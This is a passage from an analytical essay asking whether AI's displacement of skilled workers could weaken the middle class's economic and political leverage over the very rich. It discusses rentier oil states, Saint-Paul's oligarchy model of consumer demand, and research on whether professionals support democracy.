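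Governments could instead raise revenue from the AI companies. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to drop just as more people need welfare, forcing governments to strike a deal with the AI sector that gives it influence over public spending. Of these arguments, this one links lost wages to oligarchy most directly. A government that depends on five companies for revenue has to listen to each one, which it doesn't have to do with a hundred million individual taxpayers. The companies could also readily threaten to pay less tax, since, as Irwin and colleagues explain, multinationals can move ownership of software and other intangible assets to low-tax countries and record their profits there.

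Carvalho also imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to build robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays staff, so the government can no longer tax those sales and wages. The very rich do nothing like this today, but the example shows that a government can be short of revenue even in a very wealthy country.

### Officials, lawyers and auditors who refuse

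An order has no effect until somebody carries it out, and in a large government or company, carrying it out usually takes many people, most of them professionals and managers. An official can delay by asking for legal advice or written instructions. A lawyer can refuse to sign a filing, and an auditor can refuse to approve the accounts. Anyone who sees the documents can disclose them.

Refusing an order sometimes works even when someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor that evening, so the refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours. But they showed the public that the country's senior law officers thought the order was wrong. Nixon had to accept a new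 prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

Leaks by people with access to confidential files have exposed how the very rich and large companies avoid tax. Antoine Deltour, an auditor at the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, copied confidential agreements that let multinational companies pay very little tax, and journalists published them in 2014. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the American tax authority, gave journalists the tax records of thousands of the richest Americans. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. Neither man could have leaked the files if only computers had handled them.

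A scheme is more likely to stay secret when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose it needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent. If software does most of the work and only five officials are involved, the chance is about 77 percent. Real officials are not independent, because leaders choose loyal people and one refusal can encourage another, but replacing most of them would still remove many chances for someone to refuse or expose the scheme.

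Kulveit and colleagues apply this to the whole state. Judges and civil servants use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems that their owners successfully control would not challenge an order out of personal conviction. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists a similar power held by ordinary citizens, jury nullification, in which jurors acquit someone who has clearly broken a law they think unjust. Replacing jurors with software would remove that power too.

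AI companies train their systems to refuse some requests, but the developer decides which ones, and an owner who dislikes a refusal can retrain the system, which is much easier than retraining a civil service. Software might still help disclosure, because it can keep a complete record of its instructions that a court could demand to see. That protection depends on an independent court and on somebody knowing what to ask for.

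Insiders can also use their leverage against everyone else. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, studied autocracies that opened up their economies and found that about half became more repressive, although many people had expected the policy to make them freer. He argues that party officials and officers feared new rivals, and rulers who needed their support cracked down on the opposition to keep them loyal. Mexican presidents, for instance, repressed opponents they had long tolerated. Kaire suggests that AI could weaken such insiders in China by giving Xi Jinping new allies in the technology industry. A ruler who no longer needed his old elite might repress less, or there might be nobody left who could stop him.

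Even if professionals could refuse to help the very rich, they might not. Still, of the three kinds of leverage, this one belongs most clearly to the middle class and needs the fewest people. Deltour and Littlejohn needed only access to files, while a strike requires thousands of participants.

### What oil states suggest

Writers who expect AI to free governments from depending on their citizens often compare it to oil. In a rentier state, the government gets most of its income from natural resources, so it barely needs to tax its people's work. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Saudi Arabia's state revenue at about 75 percent. They expect governments funded by AI companies to behave similarly, and perhaps worse, because oil eventually runs out and still takes people to manage.

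In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income, religion and other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East, and oil did more harm to democracy in poor countries than in rich ones. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the pressure for representation, oil money pays for repression, and growth from oil doesn't move people into the educated, specialised jobs that usually go with democracy. The third is closest to the worry about AI and the middle class.

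Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found the opposite in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that comparing oil states with other countries confuses the effect of oil with that of older differences, since many oil states were autocratic before anyone found oil there. They followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found that greater dependence on resources did not make a country less democratic and, in some of their tests, made it slightly more democratic.

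In a 2014 reply to Haber and Menaldo, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued that oil began to hold back democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. Before then, much of the profit had gone abroad. If they are right, the danger to democracy comes from the government collecting the money. AI profits go to private companies, as most oil profits once did, so an American president would not automatically become as independent as a Gulf monarch. The companies' owners would gain power instead, unless the government taxed the companies heavily or took them over. Oil is therefore a better guide to how AI could produce autocracy than to how it could produce oligarchy.

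Oil states also differ widely in how they treat people they don't need to tax. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income a little above $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their survival. People can therefore keep some leverage after their taxes stop mattering, as long as they can still threaten their rulers. AI may weaken this leverage too. Carvalho cites research on China, where local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and the systems reduced it.

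Oil's share of Kuwait's government revenue rose from 88.7 percent in 2003/4 to 93.2 percent in 2007/8, according to Carnegie Endowment (2008), which noted that the country's politics were much livelier than rentier state theory predicts. Kuwait's elected parliament regularly challenged ministers. But in 2024 the emir, who didn't need parliament's consent to raise money, dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

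Norway is the usual example of a country whose oil wealth did not weaken its democracy. It gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and its national investment fund is worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant, yet it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Drago and Laine point out that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

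Like Norway before oil, the United States and Europe were democracies before AI wealth. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and owns most of its largest oil company, so its voters control income that would otherwise have gone to private owners. The United States and Europe haven't done the same with AI wealth. The comparison suggests that a democracy can survive on income that takes few workers to produce, provided it takes control of that income early.

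### Skilled workers who tie companies to a country

In *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), Torben Iversen and David Soskice give the most hopeful account of what skilled workers do for democracy. They argue that the most advanced companies can't easily leave a country, because they depend on skilled people who live close together and learn from one another, as in Silicon Valley or the City of London. A bank can move its headquarters, but it can't take along the thousands of lawyers, analysts and programmers whose knowledge it relies on. Threats to leave therefore limit governments' power to tax and regulate such companies less than many economists had argued.

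Voters also matter on this account. Educated workers gain from an advanced economy, and many others hope that they or their children will join them. Together they elect parties that fund schools and research and keep markets competitive, as advanced companies need. Democracy and advanced capitalism therefore support each other, and the skilled middle class holds them together. This picture is more peaceful than Garfinkel's because owners get what they need from voters instead of merely fearing them.

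AI could undermine the part of this account that depends on knowledge being hard to move. If a model can do much of what a cluster of analysts does, a company can use it from anywhere with a good connection, so its threat to leave becomes more believable. Some ties to place remain, since governments can tax a data centre even if its profits move, and AI companies still cluster around skilled researchers, mostly in and near San Francisco. But a few thousand very well-paid researchers cannot replace a broad middle class, and a country that attracts companies with cheap electricity has less reason to pay for universities.

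Most of the tie seems intact for now, because companies still employ their experienced professionals. The hope of joining them is more at risk, because companies are hiring fewer young graduates, which gives parents less reason to think a degree will bring their children into the advanced economy. If Iversen and Soskice are right about why these parents support that economy, that support could fade while the skilled workforce is still nearly its old size. Companies that hire few beginners will also run short of experienced staff later, unless AI has replaced them too.

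### Work that still needs a person

Most of these arguments describe an economy far from the present one, in which AI can do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. AI has kept improving quickly, so the assumption looks safer for AI's capabilities than for how quickly employers will adopt it.

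In the last row of the insurance example, the 30 remaining assessors together have as much leverage as the original 100, because no claim goes out without them. The same is true of any step that only a person can do, whether because of skill, trust or law. But a smaller group is cheaper for an employer to buy off. Paying 30 assessors an extra $50,000 a year costs $1.5 million, compared with $5 million for 100. The 70 who left have no leverage over the company. And if only the law requires a signature, the company can lobby to change it, so the assessors' position already depends on politics.

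Amodei answers several versions of this objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that many companies adopt AI slowly, but thinks this only delays the effect on jobs, since start-ups will either help those companies or replace them. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, though he doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone. Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that even if AI is better at everything, people can gain by specialising in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even small costs of dealing with people could make them not worth hiring, and their wages might be very low. This reply is reasonable for that extreme case, but it has little bearing on the next few years, in which AI will probably be much better than people at some tasks and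 worse at others.

Partial substitution therefore matters most for now, and it leaves workers with a lot of leverage. Employers can use AI without cutting staff. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei himself said in May 2026 that companies can do the same with fewer resources or do more with the same resources. A company that chooses to do more still needs its people, and may lose more than before when they leave.

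If AI replaced only office work, leverage would also shift within the workforce. Nurses, electricians and drivers would still be hard to replace, and the government would still need workers and could still tax them. But professionals would lose the leverage of having scarce skills, which lets them impose large losses without a mass strike. The very rich might then face a workforce that is still powerful overall, but depend on fewer lawyers, auditors and senior officials.

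### Votes without economic leverage

Pensioners are probably the best counterexample to the idea that political power needs economic leverage. Most have stopped working, so they can't strike, yet few politicians in rich countries dare to cut their benefits. Carvalho, who expects elites to abandon people they don't need, concedes that governments can't dismantle the welfare state and asks readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension. Pensioners' power comes from voting in large numbers. But they also have advantages that displaced professionals might lack, such as working relatives who want them looked after and expect to draw the same pension one day.

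*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI whatever happens to their jobs. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it delusional to expect democratic institutions to restrain the technology industry, and quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that despite universal suffrage "American voters were powerless against owners." That is too strong, since American voters supported the New Deal and the high taxes of the decades that followed. But owners needed millions of workers then, so we can't tell from that period what votes would achieve alone.

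*Why Democracies Survive* (2022) examined the years from 1920 to 2019 and found that economic development and party competition kept democracies going, and that democracies that began to erode survived more often than they broke down. Treisman (2021) estimated from historical data that the risk of breakdown in the United States was extremely low. But every rich democracy in the data, apart from a few with large resource incomes, depended on its citizens' work. If development protects democracy because it makes skilled people valuable, AI could remove that protection while making the country richer.

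*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a state and a civil society that each keep investing in strength. A state that gets too far ahead comes to dominate its citizens, so laws that restrain the powerful last as long as citizens are strong enough to defend them. AI could strengthen either side. A tenants' association can now get legal advice that only a landlord could once afford, while a government can watch far more people with far fewer staff.

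Votes also depend directly on the cooperation of the people who count ballots, the judges who rule on disputes, and the police and soldiers who obey the winner. As long as enough of them follow the law when a powerful person asks them not to, a country could enforce an election result against its richest citizens even if the public had lost much of the leverage that comes from work and taxes. If software took over the jobs of these officials, police and soldiers, the result would depend on whoever controlled the software.

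## Whether wealthy owners need middle-class customers

Wealthy owners who no longer need professionals as staff may still need them as customers. If so, these owners have a selfish reason to keep the middle class prosperous, even without pressure from voters or strikes. "Middle class" here means skilled workers whose pay lets them buy more than necessities.

The argument that wealthy owners need middle-class customers is older than AI. Mao's *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* repeats the union leader Walter Reuther's quip that robots do not buy cars, and *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, from Senator Sanders's office, makes the same point about what AI will produce. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini alarmed investors with an imaginary memo from June 2028, in which companies lay off white-collar workers, lose sales because of the layoffs, and cut costs by laying off more. Fortune (2026) quotes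 Citrini's line that "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods".

This only protects the middle class if owners would lose money without it, and if they could do something to save it.

### Why one company won't save its customers

In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day, which helped him mainly because fewer men quit. Legend has it that he wanted his workers to buy his cars. But he had about 14,000 workers and made more than 200,000 cars a year, so even if every worker had bought a new car every year, they would have bought less than 7 percent of his output.

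*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models how companies can each gain by replacing workers with AI, yet lose money when they all do it. Suppose ten identical companies sell to each other's workers. One of them replaces a worker who earns $100,000 with AI that costs $60,000, saving $40,000. The worker makes up a quarter of the lost income elsewhere, so their income falls by $75,000. They spent 80 percent of that on the ten companies' products, so the companies' combined sales fall by $60,000. The company that cut the job bears a tenth of that loss, $6,000, and gains $34,000 overall. If all ten companies do the same, each saves $40,000 but loses $60,000 in sales, leaving it $20,000 worse off.

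Each company gains by cutting the job whatever the others do, so a promise not to would not last. A basic income doesn't help in this model, because it raises a company's sales by the same amount whether or not the company automates. A single owner of all ten companies would keep the workers. Ten separate owners would also keep them if they had to pay a tax of $54,000 on each automated job, which is the loss each job cut imposes on the other nine companies.

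The model is more convincing about why companies won't act alone than about how much they would lose. In its basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the ten companies' products, and the $60,000 paid for AI never comes back as sales. In a whole economy, somebody receives that money and spends or invests at least part of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modeling a single industry understates the problem, since laid-off workers buy less from every industry. They also consider a version in which owners spend some of their profits, which shrinks the problem. With their illustrative numbers, in which AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, the problem disappears once owners spend half their profits on the industry's products.

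Economists made a similar objection to Citrini. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports the trading firm's reply that demand collapses only if the owners' income goes unspent. The firm says that in practice owners reinvest profits, pay them out, spend them or lose them to tax. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, thinks it plausible that a few technology firms would hoard their profits and so reduce demand, but adds that governments could tax those profits and spend the money.

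### Saint-Paul's model

If no company can maintain its customers' buying power alone, owners have to act through the government. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, asks what policies they would want. He assumes the owners, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all political power, so any redistribution has to come from their interest in their own profits.

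Everyone in the model buys one unit of the most basic good, then one of the next most basic, and so on until their money runs out. Everyone earns a basic wage for unskilled work, and skilled people earn extra, so they buy more kinds of goods.

Anyone can make any good by an old method. For each good, one owner also has a modern method that costs less per unit but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers, such as managers and engineers, however much the company sells. The owner charges what the good would cost by the old method, which is just low enough to keep competitors out, and earns the difference on each unit. The modern method is therefore worth using only if the good has enough buyers to cover the staff's wages. Every modern company pays skilled workers, and these workers are also the only customers of companies selling the less essential goods.

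AI then takes over the work of the skilled staff. Each owner saves the fixed cost, but skilled workers lose their extra pay, so everyone is left with the same basic income. Owners who sell necessities still sell to the whole population and now have lower costs. Owners who sell goods that only skilled workers could afford are left with only a handful of other oligarchs as customers.

A tax on profits, shared out equally as a basic income, can bring some of those customers back. If *l* is the basic wage, *cO* and *cN* are the old and new costs per unit, and *t* is the tax rate, people can afford every good up to rank

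*l* / (*cO*(1 − *t*) + *cN* *t*).

Suppose the wage is 1, the old cost is 1 and the new cost is 0.5. Without a tax, people can buy goods up to rank 1. A 50 percent tax takes 0.25 from the owners' initial profits of 0.5 and funds a basic income. People spend that income on further goods. The owners of those goods now make profits too, and the tax on those profits raises the basic income a little more. This continues until the basic income reaches 0.33 and people can buy goods up to rank 1.33.

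For comparison, suppose that before AI 30 percent of people were skilled and earned 1.5, and that each company spent 0.1 on its skilled staff. Profits are per head of population.

| | Before AI | AI, no tax | AI, tax of one third | AI, tax of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Highest good that unskilled workers can afford | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| Profit of a necessity's owner | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
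| Profit of good 1.2's owner | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| All owners' profits | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Each owner wants the lowest tax that lets people afford their product. That tax is one third for the owner of good 1.2 and zero for the owner of any necessity. A supermarket chain selling basic groceries is close to the owner of a necessity, while a maker of expensive electric cars is closer to the owner of good 1.2.

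### One decisive owner or the highest bidder

The outcome depends on how the owners settle their disagreements. Under one of Saint-Paul's two rules, a single decisive owner chooses the policy. If that owner sells good 1.2, people get a basic income of 0.2. Saint-Paul compares this rule to "one person, one vote", but a vote among the owners would not necessarily produce a basic income. In the example, companies sell goods ranked from 0 to 1.5 before AI, so the middle owner sells good 0.75, a necessity, and would choose no tax.

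Under the other rule, "one dollar, one vote", owners offer politicians money for particular decisions, and the highest total wins. A tax of one third costs each owner of a necessity 0.17. Each owner of a good between 1 and 1.2 gains twice that amount, but there are only a fifth as many of them. The owners of necessities can therefore offer up to 0.17 in total to prevent the tax, while the others can offer only 0.07 to get it. Saint-Paul shows that such bidding always drives the tax to zero.

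Owners as a group can't profit from giving their customers money. The basic income of 0.2 comes out of their profits, and people spend it on goods that cost half their price to make, so only 0.1 returns to the owners as profit. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Saint-Paul (2024) gives this as the reason that total profits fall as the tax rises. The same reasoning applies to an investor who owns a small share of every company. Many very rich people hold their wealth in roughly this way. In the model, they would vote against a basic income even though some of their companies would go out of business without it.

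### Restricting AI instead

Owners could also keep their customers by restricting AI, so that companies go on paying skilled staff. Saint-Paul calls this post-Fordism. The owner of good 1.2 would earn 0.05 this way, compared with 0.33 from AI with a tax of one third. A decisive owner of such a good would therefore restrict AI only if the government could not collect enough tax. If it could collect at most 20 percent of profits, people could afford goods only up to rank 1.11, so the owner of good 1.2 would have no buyers and would earn more by restricting AI.

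When owners can lobby, their position on AI depends on the tax they expect. With no tax, AI raises their total profits from 0.43 to 0.50, so they pay politicians to allow it. If they expect public pressure to force a tax above about 26 percent, AI would lower their total profits, so they pay to block it. The owners of necessities then become AI's main opponents, while some owners of less essential goods support it because the basic income would bring them customers. On this account, a public that can credibly demand a large share of AI profits might keep its old jobs instead of receiving that share.

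Saint-Paul adds two reasons why owners might favour restricting AI more than these figures indicate. Companies can try to avoid a tax on profits, but without AI they must pay skilled staff to produce anything, so salaries may be a more reliable way than the tax to give customers money to spend. Owners may also value running a company for its own sake, and far more companies survive if AI is restricted. In the example, lobbying would block AI even with no tax if each owner valued having a working company at more than 0.15, which is three times what the owner of good 1.2 earned before AI.

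### Voters, borders and prices

Saint-Paul assumes an oligarchy from the start, so his model can't show whether the need for customers would prevent one. If workers in the example could vote, they would gain from every increase in the tax up to 100 percent, because taxing profits never discourages production in this model, though real investors would object well before the rate got that high. The model also suggests that owners of companies selling the less essential goods would want a moderate tax, so they might side with voters and could split the opposition to it.

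The model also has no foreign trade. A company that sells mostly abroad would pay all of a tax on its profits but get back only part of the extra spending. Owners can also move their capital abroad, so *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that funding a basic income from capital would probably require countries to act together. An owner with customers in many countries has little reason to worry about the middle class in any one of them, unless AI harms the middle class in all of them at once.

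The assumption about prices matters more. Saint-Paul lets only the existing owner of each good use AI to make it, so no competitor appears and the price stays at 1. Citadel Securities expects AI to lower prices, which would let people buy more with the same income. If competition lowered the price in the example to 0.8, a wage of 1 would buy goods up to rank 1.25, and the owner of good 1.2 would keep customers without any tax. At a price of 0.5, people could afford goods up to rank 2, but owners would make no profit. Owners are therefore most likely to lose their customers where a few companies control AI and face little competition.

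### Selling to other owners

Owners could also sell less to the public and more to each other. A company that makes AI chips sells them to other companies, and its shareholders do well as long as those companies keep building data centres. Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, imagines companies selling energy, memory and processing power to AI systems instead of food and clothes to people. Mao agrees that an economy does not in principle need human consumers, but points out that growth led by investment or government spending has so far always ended, including in the Soviet Union and more recently in China.

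Owners can apparently do without better-off customers for a long time. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period Engels' pause, and according to Lichtenberg, he thinks the United States and Britain have been in another since the early 1970s.

The economist Laurence Kotlikoff is less sure that it can last. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, he describes a model in which young people save part of their wages and spend everything in old age. When software lowers wages, each new generation saves less, so the country has less capital and may end up poorer despite its better software. But this result depends on the old spending all they have. If the very rich reinvest their fortunes instead, the capital remains and its ownership becomes more concentrated.

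### Who does the spending now

Estimates of the richest tenth of Americans' share of consumer spending vary widely. The often-repeated figure of nearly half, which would suggest that companies can manage without other customers, came from Moody's Analytics. Moody's has since cut its estimate from 49.2 percent to 45.8 percent to take better account of taxes, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey puts the share at only 22.9 percent in 2024.

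Moody's estimates each income group's spending by using wealth data to estimate its savings, then subtracting them from its disposable income. The result is probably too high. The economist Antoine Levy notes that, on most estimates, the top tenth receives 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and benefits. Its members also save more of their income than other people do, so their share of spending must be smaller than that. The survey figure is probably too low, because people with the highest incomes are the least willing to answer questions about money. If Levy is right, the other nine-tenths of Americans still do more than 60 percent of the spending.

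The trend is uncertain too. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, is more confident that the top tenth's share has risen over the past few decades than about its level. But *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich 2026) cites an experimental government series in which the share hardly changed, going from 26.3 percent in 2000 to 25.7 percent in 2023. The Dallas Fed, using a version of the Moody's method, estimates that the top fifth's share rose only from 53 percent in the 1990s to 57 percent in the 2020s.

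Even the Moody's figure doesn't show that owners can do without the middle class, because the richest tenth includes many successful professionals. If this group really does spend that much, a fall in professional salaries would deprive companies of some of their best customers. Rising share prices also support some of this spending. Josh Bivens, an economist at EPI, thinks they have added more to total demand than investment in AI has, and that they are an even more fragile basis for growth.

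The very rich could not replace middle-class spending with their own. The United States has a little over 1,100 billionaires. If each spent $100 million a year on themselves, the total would be about $110 billion, or roughly half a percent of American consumer spending. Without middle-class customers, their companies would have to rely on investment, exports or a large number of poorer customers. In Saint-Paul's model, the owners of necessities do very well from selling to poorer customers.

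## Whether professionals oppose the very rich or side with them

The middle class restrains the very rich only if it wants to. A lawyer can use her vote and scarce skills either to defend large fortunes or to limit them. "Middle class" here mostly means educated people in white-collar jobs, although some older writers meant people who owned businesses. Most of the evidence comes from struggles between dictatorship and democracy, so it applies only indirectly to oligarchy in countries that hold elections. It is still the best record of which side middle classes choose when the choice is risky.

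### Whom Moore meant by the bourgeois

"No bourgeois, no democracy" is the best-known sentence in Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), a comparison of how several large countries modernized. Moore was thinking of merchants and manufacturers who lived off their own businesses. Kempf (2021), in *Middle Class Support for Autocracies Podcast #32*, points out that these entrepreneurs did not depend on the landed aristocracy and were not simply white-collar professionals.

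Moore stressed independence because some of the bourgeoisies he studied lacked it. In late nineteenth-century Germany, industrialists accepted the political leadership of the great landowners in return for tariffs and arms orders. Moore thought this alliance helped prepare the way for fascism. In France before the Revolution, the crown sold offices to wealthy commoners, which gave them a stake in the monarchy. Asatryan and Kalpakian (2021), in *Bryn Rosenfeld*, recall that Moore thought these sales had delayed the Revolution and therefore democracy.

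Moore meant that democracy needs a bourgeoisie, not that having one is enough. Barnes (2024), in a review of *The Autocratic Middle Class*, complains that many have turned his sentence into "if bourgeoisie, then democracy". Salaried professionals don't clearly belong to the bourgeoisie, since most of them depend on an employer for their income.

### Workers, students and the urban middle class

Later scholars doubted that even independent owners were the main force for democracy. In *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992), Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens compared the histories of Europe and the Americas. They concluded that the working class was the most consistent supporter of democracy, because it had the most to gain from the vote, and that landlords who relied on cheap labour were the most consistent opponents. The middle class demanded a say for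 itself and supported votes for poorer people when it needed workers as allies, but it often changed sides when workers seemed threatening.

In Chile, for example, doctors, lawyers and engineers joined truck owners and shopkeepers in strikes against the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, in 1972 and 1973. Professionals rarely strike, but these used their leverage to protect property from his government. Many of them welcomed the military coup that overthrew him.

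In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) tested the argument on a much larger scale. They collected data on movements that opposed governments around the world between 1900 and 2006, and recorded which social group dominated each, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants or a religious group. They then checked whether democracy followed, comparing the movements with each other and with cases without organised mass opposition.

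Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes led to democracy more often than other movements, especially in urban societies and recent decades. Peasant movements rarely brought democracy. When Dahlum and colleagues separated workers from the middle classes and accounted for other explanations, the result for workers held up very well, but evidence for the middle classes was mixed. In a plain-language summary, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), they suggest that workers do better because they can coordinate through unions, foreign labour networks and social democratic parties.

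They contrast Tunisia, where organised labour belonged to a broad coalition that negotiated a democratic transition after 2011, with Egypt, where middle-class urban professionals dominated the protests and dictatorship returned. The example is weaker now, because Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021 and then ruled by decree. That reversal doesn't contradict the statistical result, which concerns how democracies begin, not how long they last. But worker-led movements may be more common in countries that were already close to democracy, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule that out.

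Yang (2011), in *Classing Ethnicity*, argues that even in Taiwan, a textbook case of middle-class democratisation, the working classes were the real heroes of the struggle for democracy. Yang argues that scholars missed this because they looked only at formal labour organisations.

The best evidence for professionals concerns education. Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, argue that the emerging class of intellectuals was important in the wave of new democracies before the First World War. For 1989 to 1996, they find that countries where more adults had higher education moved further towards democracy on two measures of democracy. These findings are compatible with those of Dahlum and colleagues if educated people are good at starting movements and workers are good at making governments give in. Most of the democracies that intellectuals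 helped to create before 1914, including those in Russia, Iran and China, collapsed within a few years.

If industrial workers were the main force in winning democracy, this check began to weaken long before AI. Manufacturing now employs fewer than one in ten American workers. But a different group may sustain democracy once it exists. Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Throne*, surveyed about 1,000 experts on which groups supported some 2,000 political regimes between 1789 and 2020. A group counts as a support group if its withdrawal would make the regime much more likely to fall. The book identifies the urban middle class as an important support group in modern, developed democracies. On that account, rich democracies may depend on a class that did less than workers to create them.

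### Professionals on the state's payroll

In the 2000s Russia's middle class grew quickly while its government became more autocratic, the opposite of what the usual theories predicted. Bryn Rosenfeld, a political scientist now at Cornell University, attributed this to how much of the new middle class worked for the state. Asatryan and Kalpakian cite her figures for the state's share of middle-class jobs: 59 percent in Russia, 81 percent in Belarus and 87 percent in Azerbaijan. Kazakhstan's president at the time, Nursultan Nazarbayev, openly wanted a middle class that "has something to lose, which does not want a revolution".

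Rosenfeld (2020), in *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, used surveys with detailed job histories from 27 post-communist countries. She counted people as middle class if they had some higher education and a white-collar job. Across the whole sample, middle-class people supported democracy more than others did, but in the autocracies this was true only of those who worked in the private sector. A state career reduced support for democracy in the autocracies, most strongly among middle-class professionals.

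Barnes describes two tests of whether state jobs change people's opinions or whether people who already like the government choose those jobs. Both suggest that the job changed the opinion. Rosenfeld surveyed Russian undergraduates and found that those heading for state careers supported democracy as much as those heading for private ones. She also used a Ukrainian study that interviewed the same people in 2003, 2004 and 2007, and found that support for democracy fell after people joined the state sector, not before.

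State employment also changed what people did. After Russia's disputed election of December 2011, large crowds protested against electoral fraud. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, used a method from epidemiology to compare people surveyed at the demonstrations with the population at large. Professionals who worked for the state were much less likely to attend, even after she accounted for their ideology. She estimates that another 90,000 people would have joined if state-employed professionals had protested at the same rate as those in the private sector.

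In her interview with Kempf, Rosenfeld gives several reasons for this loyalty. State professionals have few other places to work. Belarus had no private hospitals as recently as 2016, and only about 6.5 percent of Russia's were private. A new government might also replace them with its own supporters. Official salaries are often low, so some doctors, teachers and officials rely on bribes, and honest courts would threaten that income.

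Asatryan and Kalpakian object to her definition of the middle class because many academics, teachers and scientists in these countries are poor. Their objection applies more to the label "middle class" than to the result, which still shows that educated people's politics depends on who employs them.

More broadly, professionals tend to side with whoever pays them. The loss of support for democracy that Rosenfeld found among state employees was specific to autocracies, so a state salary does not in itself turn people against democracy. The effect seems to depend on who controls the employer and how easily an employee could find another one. Barnes points out that Rosenfeld writes about "state dependency" but never about "capitalist dependency", the reliance of private employees on the owners of their companies. The private-sector professionals Rosenfeld studied were independent of the dictator,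 but not necessarily of those owners. In a country where the very rich own the large employers, private employment could make professionals just as cautious towards them.

Google's history fits this reasoning. In 2018, when programmers could easily find other jobs, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In 2024, after the technology job market had weakened, Google dismissed about 50 people over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. The later protesters had occupied offices, so the two cases are not strictly comparable. But AI could make outcomes like the one in 2024 more common if it leaves professionals with fewer employers to choose from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American workers of every age have become less likely to leave their jobs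 since 2022. A lack of alternatives could explain this, but so could high interest rates.

Insecurity may also attract people to strong leaders. *Does the emerging middle class support democracy?*, which uses the World Values Survey, found that middle-class people in China were more likely than others there to favour democracy. Yet compared with the middle classes in other groups of countries, they were the most likely to support strong leaders and the least likely to demonstrate or strike. Those who worried about their jobs, their children's education or state surveillance were more likely to want a strong leader or army rule, and were more active in politics. The survey can't show that worry caused these opinions, and in China it may not be safe to give honest answers. But many people associate this mix of worry, political activity and support for a strongman with Germany before Hitler.

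### German office workers before 1933

Germany had about 3.5 million salaried employees in the mid-1920s, and for decades their number had grown much faster than the number of manual workers. In the late 1920s large offices installed punch-card and bookkeeping machines. The journalist Siegfried Kracauer, who interviewed clerks in Berlin for *The Salaried Masses* (1930), described how the machines took over work that had required commercial training, and how employers discarded older staff. The Depression then left several hundred thousand white-collar employees out of work.

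Many of these people thought of themselves as a class above manual workers, even when they earned no more. A 1911 law had given them their own pension scheme. One of their largest unions was nationalist and antisemitic and excluded women. When the Nazis made their breakthrough in the 1930 election, the sociologist Theodor Geiger wrote of a "panic in the middle class". The standard explanation came to be that salaried employees who feared sinking into the working class voted for a party that promised to restore their status.

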